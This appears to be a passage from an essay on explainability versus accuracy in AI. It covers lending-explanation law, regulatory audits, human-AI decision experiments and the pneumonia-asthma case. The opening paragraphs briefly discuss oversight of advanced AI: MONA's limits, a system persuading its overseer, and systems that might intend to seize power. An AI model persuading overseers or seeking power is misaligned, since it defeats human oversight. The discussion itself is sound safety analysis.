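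MONA can also be criticised on safety grounds. An overseer can approve a harmful step by mistake, and MONA still rewards a step that merely looks good. Letting the system argue for its steps may inform the overseer, but it also gives the system more opportunity to persuade. MONA removes only one incentive for bad plans, and a system could still acquire them in other ways. In early 2025 MONA's designers advised against using it on the systems of the time, whose failures they considered limited and fixable. They wanted it ready for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

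A government could impose a similar burden by requiring developers to explain the decisions of very capable AI systems. Supporters could present this as a milder alternative to pausing AI development. The burden would be heaviest for systems that rely on concepts foreign to people, which are probably also the hardest to make safe, so developers would have a reason to build other kinds of systems. The explanation could come from separate, well-tested AI tools that change features of a case and record when the decision changes, instead of from the system itself.

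This works best for narrow decisions, such as whether a plant in a photograph is a tree or a bush. It is much harder to apply to whether a system intends to seize power, because the answer may depend on the system's beliefs about its chances and not on anything in the question. Investigators would have to find those beliefs inside the model and alter them, which might be impossible or dangerous, and a developer could wrongly claim to have found them. A broad law might block valuable software, and a narrow one would leave loopholes. Countries would also hesitate to accept the burden if they expected their rivals not to enforce the same rule.

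The wording of the requirement would also matter. If a law asked only for arguments that an inspector could check, a developer could add a translator and leave the system's decisions unchanged. This would avoid almost all of the loss in decision quality but give the public little of the safety benefit.

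## How transparency rules change what firms deploy

Lenders in many countries already have a legal duty to explain their decisions, so lending is a good place to look for pressure toward simpler models. A lender can respond by switching to a simpler model, which may lower the quality of its decisions. It can also keep a black box and add post hoc explanations, or build a complex model that lets it identify the reasons for each refusal. Its choice depends partly on the wording of the law and how strictly anyone checks the explanations.

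### What lenders have to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give applicants the specific, principal reasons for refusing them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) explains how these rules apply to AI. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the notice cannot leave out a principal one. The lender cannot just tell applicants that their score was too low or tick the nearest reason on a sample form. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the age of a car lowered the score, the notice must mention it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

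The 2022 circular barred lenders from using complex algorithms, including black boxes, only when this would prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also noted that post hoc explanations are approximations. Lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists it among the withdrawn documents. The act and Regulation B still apply. Liput's trade magazine article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) describes a new circular from May 2026 with much the same content, but this is probably a mistaken reference to the 2022 circular. The CFPB's *Recent updates* lists no such document, and Vaquill AI's *CFPB API* (2026), a guide to a legal database, shows the series of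 circulars ending in 2024.

In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, but telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, provides for a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The act counts most systems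 that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

All these laws require reasons without requiring a simple model. A duty to give reasons doesn't reduce accuracy if the lender can find the true reasons for a complex model's decisions. For example, the lender only has to rerun the model with a lower debt figure to tell an applicant that 2,000 euros less debt would have led to approval. A duty to use a simple model restricts which decisions the lender can reach, so it can lower their quality even if every explanation is perfect.

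### When a regulator should insist on a simple model

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out when a regulator should require simple models and when it should allow complex ones and audit them. In their theory, a lender chooses a model to predict who will repay, and it wants the predictions to be as accurate as possible. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between ethnic groups or fewer losses in a recession. It cannot take in the whole model. It sees only a summary, which is a straight-line formula relating the model's predictions to a few variables. The regulator decides what the summary must look like, and the lender may then use any model that fits. The result is:

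Lender's model = part covered by the summary, as the regulator wants it + everything else, as the lender wants it

One of their examples is home-equity credit lines, which let people borrow against their homes. Applicants who have one are more likely to repay in normal times but less likely to in a recession, and the regulator cares about the recession. The figures below are invented and give the predicted chance of repayment for four equally large groups of applicants.

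| Applicant | Lender's model | Regulator's preferred model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, has a credit line | 91% | 85% | 88% |
| No missed payments, no credit line | 85% | 91% | 88% |
| Missed payments, has a credit line | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| Missed payments, no credit line | 69% | 75% | 72% |

The simple model uses only missed payments. It differs from the regulator's preferred model by 3 points for everyone, while the lender's model differs by 6. If these were the only options, the regulator should insist on the simple model.

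An audit may do better, depending on what it measures. Missed payments affect the lender's predictions most, so a general summary would focus on them, showing an average prediction of 88% for applicants without missed payments and 72% for the rest. The regulator's preferred model has the same averages, so the lender would pass without changing anything. An audit of credit lines would show average predictions of 83% for applicants who have one and 77% for those who don't, when the regulator wants the reverse. To comply, the lender would subtract 6 points from the prediction for everyone with a credit line and add 6 for everyone else. Its model would then match the regulator's preferred one exactly and would still use both missed payments and credit lines.

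Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this. A complex model with an audit is better for the regulator when:

disagreement that the audit misses < detail that the simple model loses

The left side is the part of the difference between the lender's and regulator's preferred models that the audited variables cannot explain. The right side is the part of the regulator's preferred model that a simple formula cannot reproduce. Both are averages of squared differences. In the example, the general audit leaves 6² = 36 unexplained and the simple model's loss is 3² = 9, so the simple model is better. The audit of credit lines leaves nothing unexplained, so the complex model is better. The complex model would also be better under the general audit if the lender's predictions were only 2 points from what the regulator wanted.

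A regulator should therefore choose the audit variables that best capture the disagreement, even if they reveal little about the model's overall behaviour. Many popular explanation tools are instead designed to preserve as much information as possible about the average prediction.

When a model can be flexible, some differences between its maker and its user require no audit. Suppose the maker of a medical test and a hospital agree on the risk for every type of patient, but the hospital has more elderly patients. A flexible model can be accurate for both old and young, so both sides want the same model. A simple model has to give up accuracy for one group to gain it for the other, and the maker may make that trade in a way that suits its other customers. The simplicity requirement therefore creates the conflict. This reasoning does not account for the limits of real data, which can force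 a flexible model to make similar trades.

The theory assumes that the regulator knows almost as well as the lender how applicants' characteristics relate to repayment, because the regulator needs this knowledge to decide what the summary should look like. A regulator without good data of its own might set the wrong targets and make a sound model worse.

### Testing audits on credit card records

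Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on credit files from about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the files to predict default within two years, and tested them on the rest. The complex model was XGBoost with 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses but did not include it in the models. Each model approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The approval gap is the approval rate of majority applicants minus that of minority applicants.

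| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's complex model, general audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Lender's complex model, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender's version | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's version | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted audit, the lender's predictions were about 10% worse than with no audit but still about 10% better than those of the regulator's simple model. Both the lender and the regulator were therefore better off than under a rule requiring a simple model. Most of the gain came from having any audit, since the general audit closed four-fifths of the gap. In the paper's results, the simple model leaves a gap of 1.0 point. The introduction understates this effect by saying that the model cuts the gap by only 1.0 point.

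The general audit covered the five variables that best predicted repayment. The targeted audit covered the five, such as average credit card limit, that best predicted whether a borrower belonged to a minority. Both audits changed how much weight the variables had. In the general audit, for example, the regulator made the lender give less weight to the share of a borrower's accounts with late payments. As a result, the predicted default rate fell by 1.1 points for someone whose share was 10 points higher than another borrower's.

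The near-zero gap applies only to approvals at the 85% cutoff. Under the targeted audit, the average predicted chance of repayment was still 4.0 points higher for majority applicants, slightly more than the 3.5-point gap under the regulator's simple model. Minority borrowers could therefore pay more if the lender used the scores to set interest rates.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about predictions in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad ones. Compared with no regulation, requiring the regulator's simple model lowered the recession error by 1.5%, while the targeted audit lowered it by 12.5%. The lender also did better under the audit than with the regulator's simple model, but under the weights the researchers gave to good and bad times, it would have done even better with a simple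 model it chose itself. The claim that the lender and the regulator both prefer a complex model with a targeted audit therefore depends on who designs the simple model.

The simple model that Blattner and colleagues tested was a weak baseline, because it used only five of 518 variables and had to treat each effect as a straight line. On the FICO credit data, an interpretable additive model was at least as accurate as boosted trees. Their comparison shows that a very short formula loses accuracy, but a law that allowed any interpretable model might reduce accuracy much less.

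An audit also cannot replace a refusal notice. A regulator can learn from it that a model treats credit lines too generously without learning why the model refused a particular applicant.

US regulators may no longer want to close the kind of gap the targeted audit addresses. In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintended differences between groups, according to Hosie, Johnson and Yarows's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives July 21 as its effective date and notes that courts might not agree with the bureau's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began a lawsuit against the rule. An audit aimed at losses in a recession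 would not depend on the lawsuit's outcome.

A regulator could instead wait and fine lenders for bad results. But results arrive late, and many defaults may be due to bad luck rather than a bad model. Blattner and colleagues expect that fines alone could make lenders too cautious, and suggest combining them with audits.

### How explanation rules affect competition

An explanation rule can leave customers worse off even when it doesn't change any decisions. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two firms that sell an AI-based product, such as loans. Each firm chooses how to explain its decisions, then the quality of its product, then its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality and explanations. The government can require both firms to explain at a certain level, let each firm decide whether to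 explain at that level, or not regulate explanations.

Requiring some explanation often makes society better off in this model, but requiring full explanation can leave both firms and customers worse off. The model sets the cost of producing explanations to zero and leaves out the risk that explanations would help rivals or attackers, so neither causes the harm.

The harm comes from competition. Explanations make the product more attractive, so firms can charge more for it. When explanations are optional, firms can also offer different products, which gives customers more choice and helps the firms avoid a price war they could not sustain. A uniform requirement removes one way they can differ.

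Suppose two lenders each charge a fee of 100 euros. Full explanations are worth 30 euros each to 30 of every 100 customers and 5 euros each to the other 70. Customers get used to one lender's style of explanation and stop shopping around, so both lenders raise their fees by 15 euros. The 30 customers who value explanations more gain 15 euros each, and the other 70 lose 10 euros each. The 100 customers together lose 250 euros, though both lenders approve the same people as before.

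In this study, any fall in product quality would happen because firms expected less profit from it, not because models that people can understand predict less accurately. Quality may include the accuracy of a product's AI, but it also includes things like how quickly a loan arrives, and firms choose how much to spend on it. The study is therefore an argument against some transparency rules, but it isn't evidence that the best decisions are hard to explain.

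Mohammadi and colleagues also find that an unregulated market can do as well as a regulated one, because firms gain by offering explanations that customers value. This argument seems weaker when a lender refuses a loan, because the lender will earn nothing from the rejected applicant and so has little commercial reason to explain the decision well.

### Applicants who change their behaviour to suit the rule

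Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, show that publishing an algorithm can benefit the firm that uses it, though not always the people it evaluates. Firms often say they keep their algorithms secret because applicants would game them. However, publication may give people a reason to improve qualities the firm values, and in some cases the algorithm predicts better once people know how it works.

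In an invented example, half of a lender's 100 applicants are careful with money. Each loan to a careful applicant earns 5 euros on average, and each loan to anyone else loses 5. The lender has noticed that careful people often use a budgeting app, so it secretly accepts only applicants who use one. It accepts 40 careful applicants and 10 careless ones, for a profit of 150 euros. If the lender published this rule, everybody would install the app, and having it would no longer show who was careful.

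But the lender could instead publish a rule that accepts anyone who clears their card debt before applying. Suppose only the careful applicants can manage this, and having less debt makes them more likely to repay, so each loan now earns 7 euros. The lender's profit rises to 350 euros. The rule would not work in secret, because applicants would not know to clear their debt. The careless applicants who used to get loans no longer get them, and the careful ones have to pay off debts they might have preferred to keep.

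The outcome depends on how easy the new requirement is to fake. If careless applicants could borrow from a friend for a week to pay off their cards, all applicants would look alike again. Lending to all of them would earn 100 euros, less than the 150 euros from the secret rule.

Refusal notices reveal much less than a published algorithm, since each covers a single case and US lenders need not explain how a factor counted. The explanation the EU court suggested is more useful for gaming, because it can show an applicant exactly what change would have led to approval. A lender worried about gaming has a reason to drop factors that are easy to fake, even if they predict well. Its decisions might then become less accurate, even though nobody has asked it to use a simpler model.

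### Firms that need explanations themselves

A firm may also want an explainable model to avoid breaking the law. The economists Xavier Lambin and Adrien Raizonville treat explainability as a business decision because a firm that understands its algorithm is better able to comply. Lenders currently face this risk. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* reported a Federal Reserve warning that the rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair practices. A lender needs to know how its model uses such records to tell whether the warning applies to it.

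Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lender's black-box model relies on an illegal proxy, and the fine would be 5 million euros, so the expected fine is 500,000 euros. If an interpretable model would let the lender catch and fix the problem 80% of the time, it would save an expected 400,000 euros in fines. The lender should choose it if the lost accuracy costs less than that. Zhang's calculation for the coupon mailing also compared fines with the cost of lost accuracy, but there the fine was for failing to explain.

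This reasoning holds only if the firm wants to comply. An interpretable model also makes violations easier for a regulator to find, so a firm that profits from a violation might prefer a black box. A duty to explain matters most for such firms, because the others already have some reason to understand their models.

### Explanations that meet the duty but miss the reasons

A firm can also meet a duty to explain without learning or revealing why its model made a decision. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), the philosopher Boris Babic and the law professor Glenn Cohen argue that this is the usual result when firms use post hoc explanations. People who want an explanation generally want the actual reasons, so that they can plan what to do next or judge whether someone is to blame. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate program, so they cannot rely on it for either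 purpose. For example, if debts matter most for the average applicant, the program may give debt as the reason for a rejection that was really based on a postcode, and paying off the debt would not help. Babic and Cohen would rather use interpretable models where suitable and openly accept that these are sometimes less accurate.

US law requires the reasons in a lender's notice to be factors that the lender actually scored, but compliance is hard to check. An applicant can test the notice only by reapplying, and the CFPB has withdrawn the circular that told lenders to validate their post hoc explanations.

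Defenders can also point out that the lender could have rerun the black box with lower debts, seen that the answer was still no, and removed that reason from the notice. Such tests can be accurate however complex the model is, but they can miss reasons. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with either a recent default or a very high balance. If an applicant has both, changing only one doesn't change the answer, so a lender that tested only single changes would find no reason for the refusal.

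People are not very good at explaining their own decisions either. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this point to Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, who suggested judging an AI system by its outputs over time. That method works poorly for refusals, because a lender learns whether the people it approved repaid but never whether the people it refused would have. A model could therefore wrongly turn down thousands of good borrowers and still have an excellent record.

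Babic and Cohen's objection is strongest where the law promises people the actual reasons for a decision. It is weaker against audits like those Blattner and colleagues propose. The summaries used in these audits also leave out most of what a model does, but a regulator can use one to measure a particular disagreement without treating it as the reason anyone was refused.

Regulators could also reject any reason that a lender cannot verify. That would make some black-box models unusable, and the lenders that rely on them might have to give up accuracy.

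### Whether lenders have chosen simpler models

There is little direct evidence that explanation rules have made lenders use simpler models. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the US duty to give reasons pushed credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to work on more explainable AI models. This shows that the law influenced what firms built, but not that the models became simpler or less accurate. A developer can make a complex model easier to explain by restricting it, for example by ensuring that an extra missed payment never improves anyone's score.

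Liput describes new mortgage platforms that are moving lending decisions into increasingly automated "black boxes", and advises lenders to document how they turn a model's outputs into reasons for customers. If this is typical, firms have responded to the duty to explain by adding explanations while keeping the complex model. But this is one executive's account, and it gives no figures. Pressure on banks may be growing, since PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

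The credit card study does not settle the question either, because its lender is simulated and the researchers chose which models it could use. Switching from the unrestricted complex model to the lender's own five-variable formula raised prediction error by 18%, which suggests how much accuracy a bank could lose by simplifying its model. But the study does not show that any bank made such a switch.

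The withdrawal of the 2022 circular offers one way to test whether transparency rules change which models lenders use. If the circular had discouraged lenders from using black-box models, those models should have spread faster in consumer lending after May 2025 than in similar work that requires no refusal notice, such as fraud detection. The comparison is needed because AI models improved quickly over the same period, and lenders might have adopted them anyway. A bank that uses a simple scorecard is not enough evidence, because it may be avoiding legal trouble or it may have found, as Bruce Hoadley did at Fair Isaac, that a more complex model predicted no better.

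## Whether explanations leave the people concerned better off

A lender that switches to a simpler model may predict less accurately and still leave its customers better off, if the model's explanations prevent enough mistakes or help people correct them. Testing the argument's fourth premise, that the people concerned end up worse off, therefore means comparing the value lost with the value the explanations add, both for people who decide with AI advice and for those the decisions are about.

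### Medical students with explained advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each to diagnose. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then revise their answers. The more points they put on the correct diagnosis, the more they earned. Some randomly chosen students also saw the AI's reasons, such as the symptoms and test results that pointed to its answer. The AI was right in about 73.4% of cases.

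Explanations raised accuracy, meaning the probability students gave to the correct diagnosis, by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right. They lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. These figures come from the abstract of a working draft that is inconsistent about its main result. A table in the draft puts the gain at 6.3 points and the loss at 4.9, and the text puts them at 6.0 and 4.4. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right:

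Net effect = p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong

| AI accuracy | Net effect in points, from the abstract | Net effect in points, from the table |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| 50% | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| 60% | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| 73.4% | +1.9 | +3.3 |
| 90% | +3.4 | +5.2 |

Khanna and colleagues report a net gain of 3.2 points, which fits the figures in their text but not those in their abstract. On either set of figures in the table above, explanations help on balance as long as the AI is right more than about half the time.

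The calculation assumes that the gain and loss stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, but they probably would not, because students who knew an AI was often wrong would trust it less. It also gives a lost point the same weight as a gained point. At 73.4% accuracy, the abstract's figures would imply net harm if each lost point mattered more than about 2.6 times as much as each gained point, as it might when a wrong diagnosis leads to dangerous treatment.

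Wrong advice did most of its harm even without an explanation. Students who started with the right diagnosis gave it a probability of about 80%. After wrong advice, this fell to 36% without an explanation and 21% with one. Khanna and colleagues also used the changes in students' answers to estimate how accurate the students thought the AI was. With explanations, students acted as if it was 88% accurate when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 84% and 76%. Explanations therefore made good and bad advice more persuasive by similar amounts.

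The experiment compared the same AI with and without explanations, so it did not include any accuracy lost by using a simpler model. The draft's table allows a rough estimate of how much loss would cancel the benefit. Students who saw explanations averaged 93.7% when the AI was right and 9.4% when it was wrong, so each percentage point of AI accuracy was worth about 0.84 points to them. A gain of 3.3 points would disappear if the explainable AI were about four points less accurate than the black box. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the AI's existing mistakes may be on unusually hard cases, and students might catch more of a simpler model's additional mistakes. On ordinary tables of data, interpretable models lose between nothing measurable and a few points of accuracy, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

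### Other comparisons with and without explanations

Researchers do not consistently find even a small benefit from explanations. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people online to judge either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant had reoffended. Each person made 50 judgments with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and a short rule that explained it. On the income task, where the AI was right 84% of the time, predictions made people more accurate, but adding the rule made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, where the AI was right 69% of the time, neither kind of help changed accuracy significantly.

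Only 14 of the 200 people who received AI advice were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had not seen explanations. The other 186 would have done at least as well by accepting every one of its predictions.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI, but in a comparison covering 7,706 participants, they did little better than people given only the AI's predictions. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

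Results for doctors look somewhat better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% when they also saw explanations, although 20 of them did worse. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnosis. One example is a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but the AI's predictions may account for much of that rise.

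The results may be mixed because people in most experiments never find out whether the AI was right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people working with an AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse when people got explanations without feedback and 0.30 better when they got both, though the uncertainty range for the second figure included zero. Only ten of the studies gave any participants feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Alufaisan and colleagues told people after every judgment whether they had been right, and explanations still made no clear difference, so feedback isn't always enough.

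### When people check the advice

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. An explanation could reduce overreliance by exposing a mistake, but often it makes the answer more convincing instead. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations. Much of the increase was on questions the AI got wrong, and people's overall accuracy hardly changed.

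Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. In an invented example, an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents. If checking always reveals the right answer, it earns an extra 10 cents on average. Someone who would pay 15 cents to avoid the effort will accept the AI's answer unchecked. Checking becomes worthwhile if an explanation reduces the effort to the equivalent of 5 cents, or if the reward rises to a dollar.

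In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on the AI when the maze was easy, but they did when it was harder, especially if they took less effort to understand. Paying participants more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Participants valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to follow or the task was hard.

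Mazes suit this approach because checking a proposed route for walls is much quicker than finding a route. Medical explanations often lack this advantage. A student can confirm that the patient has the symptoms the AI mentions, but has to do most of the diagnostic work to know whether those symptoms rule out the other four diagnoses. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

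This result somewhat supports simple explanations, but only if they make mistakes easier to find. "The patient has a fever" is simpler than a list of five test results, but it may be useless for checking a diagnosis. Rewarding an AI for short explanations could therefore lower the quality of its advice without making people better at rejecting bad advice.

### What an explanation can add to a decision

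Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to work out when an explanation can improve a decision. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of information relates to the outcome. Let X be the information about a case, Y the AI's prediction and Z an explanation calculated from X and Y. If R is the best average result the ideal decision-maker can achieve with the information in brackets:

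R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, who could already work out everything it reveals about the outcome. Real people can benefit from one because they overlook information or do not know what it means. An explanation might also include information that the AI had and the person did not.

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and skipping it is worth 0.5. If 40% of patients have the disease and the doctor knows nothing else, skipping every biopsy is best, because a biopsy is worth only 0.4 on average. Then a scan divides the patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of disease and one with a 10% chance. Doing biopsies only on the first group raises the average value from 0.5 to 0.6. An explanation that draws attention to the scan could add 0.1 for a doctor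 who had been ignoring it, but nothing for one who already used it correctly.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments this way. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have come from the explanation's content. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to the information people already used, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

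A designer can start by measuring how well people make a decision without explanations. If they already use the available information well, no explanation can improve that decision much, and using a less accurate model to provide one would probably make it worse. An explanation may still help with a different decision, such as whether to use the model at all.

### The model that rated asthma patients as low risk

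The best-known case for readable models comes from a US project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also trained a model made of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

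Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pneumonia patients with asthma in the records died less often than the others. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there more than offset their added risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The neural network had learned from the same kind of records and had probably picked up the same pattern. Nobody could tell by reading it whether it had, or what other patterns of this kind it contained. The researchers decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, which was less accurate.

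Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in a 2015 paper. They used a readable additive model that included interactions between some pairs of inputs, and it predicted about as well as the black boxes they tried. It too showed asthma lowering the risk, but this time an expert could see the effect and remove it.

The error arose because predicting what happened under past treatment is different from deciding on future treatment:

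The model estimated: P(death | asthma, usual treatment)

The decision needed: P(death | asthma, sent home) compared with P(death | asthma, admitted)

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care and 200 would die at home, while 110 of every 1,000 other patients die. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk of death matches the hospital records exactly. But sending those patients home because their risk is below average would cause 150 extra deaths per 1,000. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care.

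*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* mentions researchers who would rely on rigorous testing of medical AI instead of explanations. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the asthma error. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice could have found it, but would have put patients in danger. Someone could also have changed "asthma" to "no asthma" in each record and compared the neural network's predictions, but only if they had thought to test asthma, whereas a readable model can reveal a mistake that nobody was looking for.

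An explanation exposes a model's mistake only if the reader knows enough to recognise it. Doctors could see that a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia was wrong, but they might have accepted a false rule that sounded reasonable. Removing the asthma effect from the model may not be enough, because other data, such as a patient's medicines, can carry the same information.

The case is strong evidence against choosing a model by its accuracy on past records alone, but weaker evidence for using only interpretable models. The readable rules came from a separate model, which revealed a danger in the neural network but did not replace it. A hospital could train a readable model, use it to look for such errors, correct the data or change the prediction task, and then use a black box. The black box might still have learned something harmful that the readable model had not.

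### What people say they want

People may value an explanation of an AI decision about them even if it doesn't improve the decision. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of such attitudes, with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated explanations as important for most uses of AI, and most important when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

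Participants chose a point on a scale between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when stakes were high, although the effect of stakes was extremely small in the largest study. The overall preference was also modest, with the average answer only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and answers varied widely. Nussberger and colleagues note that their instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

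Whether explanations leave people better off may depend on what the AI is deciding. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. The 36 jurors spent five days questioning experts and discussing three imaginary systems in each of four situations. The table shows how many voted for each system.

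| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, jurors mainly wanted the best result. One said of kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Outside health care, they thought explanations could help people improve their prospects and make biases easier to find and fix. A rejected job applicant can use the reasons to prepare a better application, while a stroke patient needs treatment within hours and can do little with the reasons for a diagnosis.

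The juries do not show how much accuracy people would give up in practice, because the organisers chose accuracy levels that made the choices clear. Jurors also had to accept those levels as given. A patient who prefers the more accurate system presumably wants better treatment, and the asthma case shows that a system can be more accurate on past records without leading to better treatment.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the United States to choose between equally accurate AIs. One reasoned like a thoughtful person, one explained its reasoning accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one could not explain how it reached its answer. A clear majority chose the AI with human-like reasoning in five of 16 areas, including bail, military targeting and allocating medical resources. For kidney allocation and self-driving cars, over a quarter of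 participants said it was essential that the AI decide much as they themselves would with enough time and information.

This is compatible with the jurors' votes on kidneys, because people can want familiar reasoning when it doesn't reduce accuracy and still give it up for a more accurate match. The survey also suggests that people want more than simplicity, since a short rule can be easy to follow and still seem a strange way to decide who gets a kidney.

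### Decision-makers who avoid explanations

An explanation can't help the person it concerns if the decision-maker prefers not to see it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers whose choices affected real $10,000 loans. They used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default and could also ask for explanations, some of which showed that the AI counted being female or non-White against a borrower.

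Participants whose bonus depended on repayment looked at the predictions more often, but they also avoided the explanations more often. Altiorem's summary of the experiment, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that avoidance rose by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies an increase from about 45% to 54%. The effect faded when the explanations covered only financial factors or when borrowers' race and gender were hidden. This fits Chan's interpretation that people wanted to profit from the predictions without having to know that they were discriminating.

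When explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally, according to Altiorem. This meant overriding the recommendation that would earn the lender most, but it may be the better choice if the goal includes not penalising people for their race or gender.

Recognising bias does not always lead people to correct it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations made participants more likely to notice that a model was unfair when it used gender directly, but their own decisions became less equal between men and women. When the model used a substitute for gender, explanations did not help participants notice the unfairness, and their decisions again became less equal, though more accurate.

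In a second experiment, Chan found that people undervalued explanations, even ones that would have helped them predict repayment. After participants received private information that made an explanation more useful, they offered about a quarter less for it. A short tutorial raised their offers by a similar amount. Low demand for explanations is therefore poor evidence that they have little value to the decision-maker or the borrower.

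### Being able to contest a decision

A person who contests a decision asks for a review by someone with the authority to change it, and an explanation can show them what to challenge. But as van der Veer and colleagues point out, a more explainable system may also make more mistakes, so the people affected by its decisions will not necessarily prefer it.

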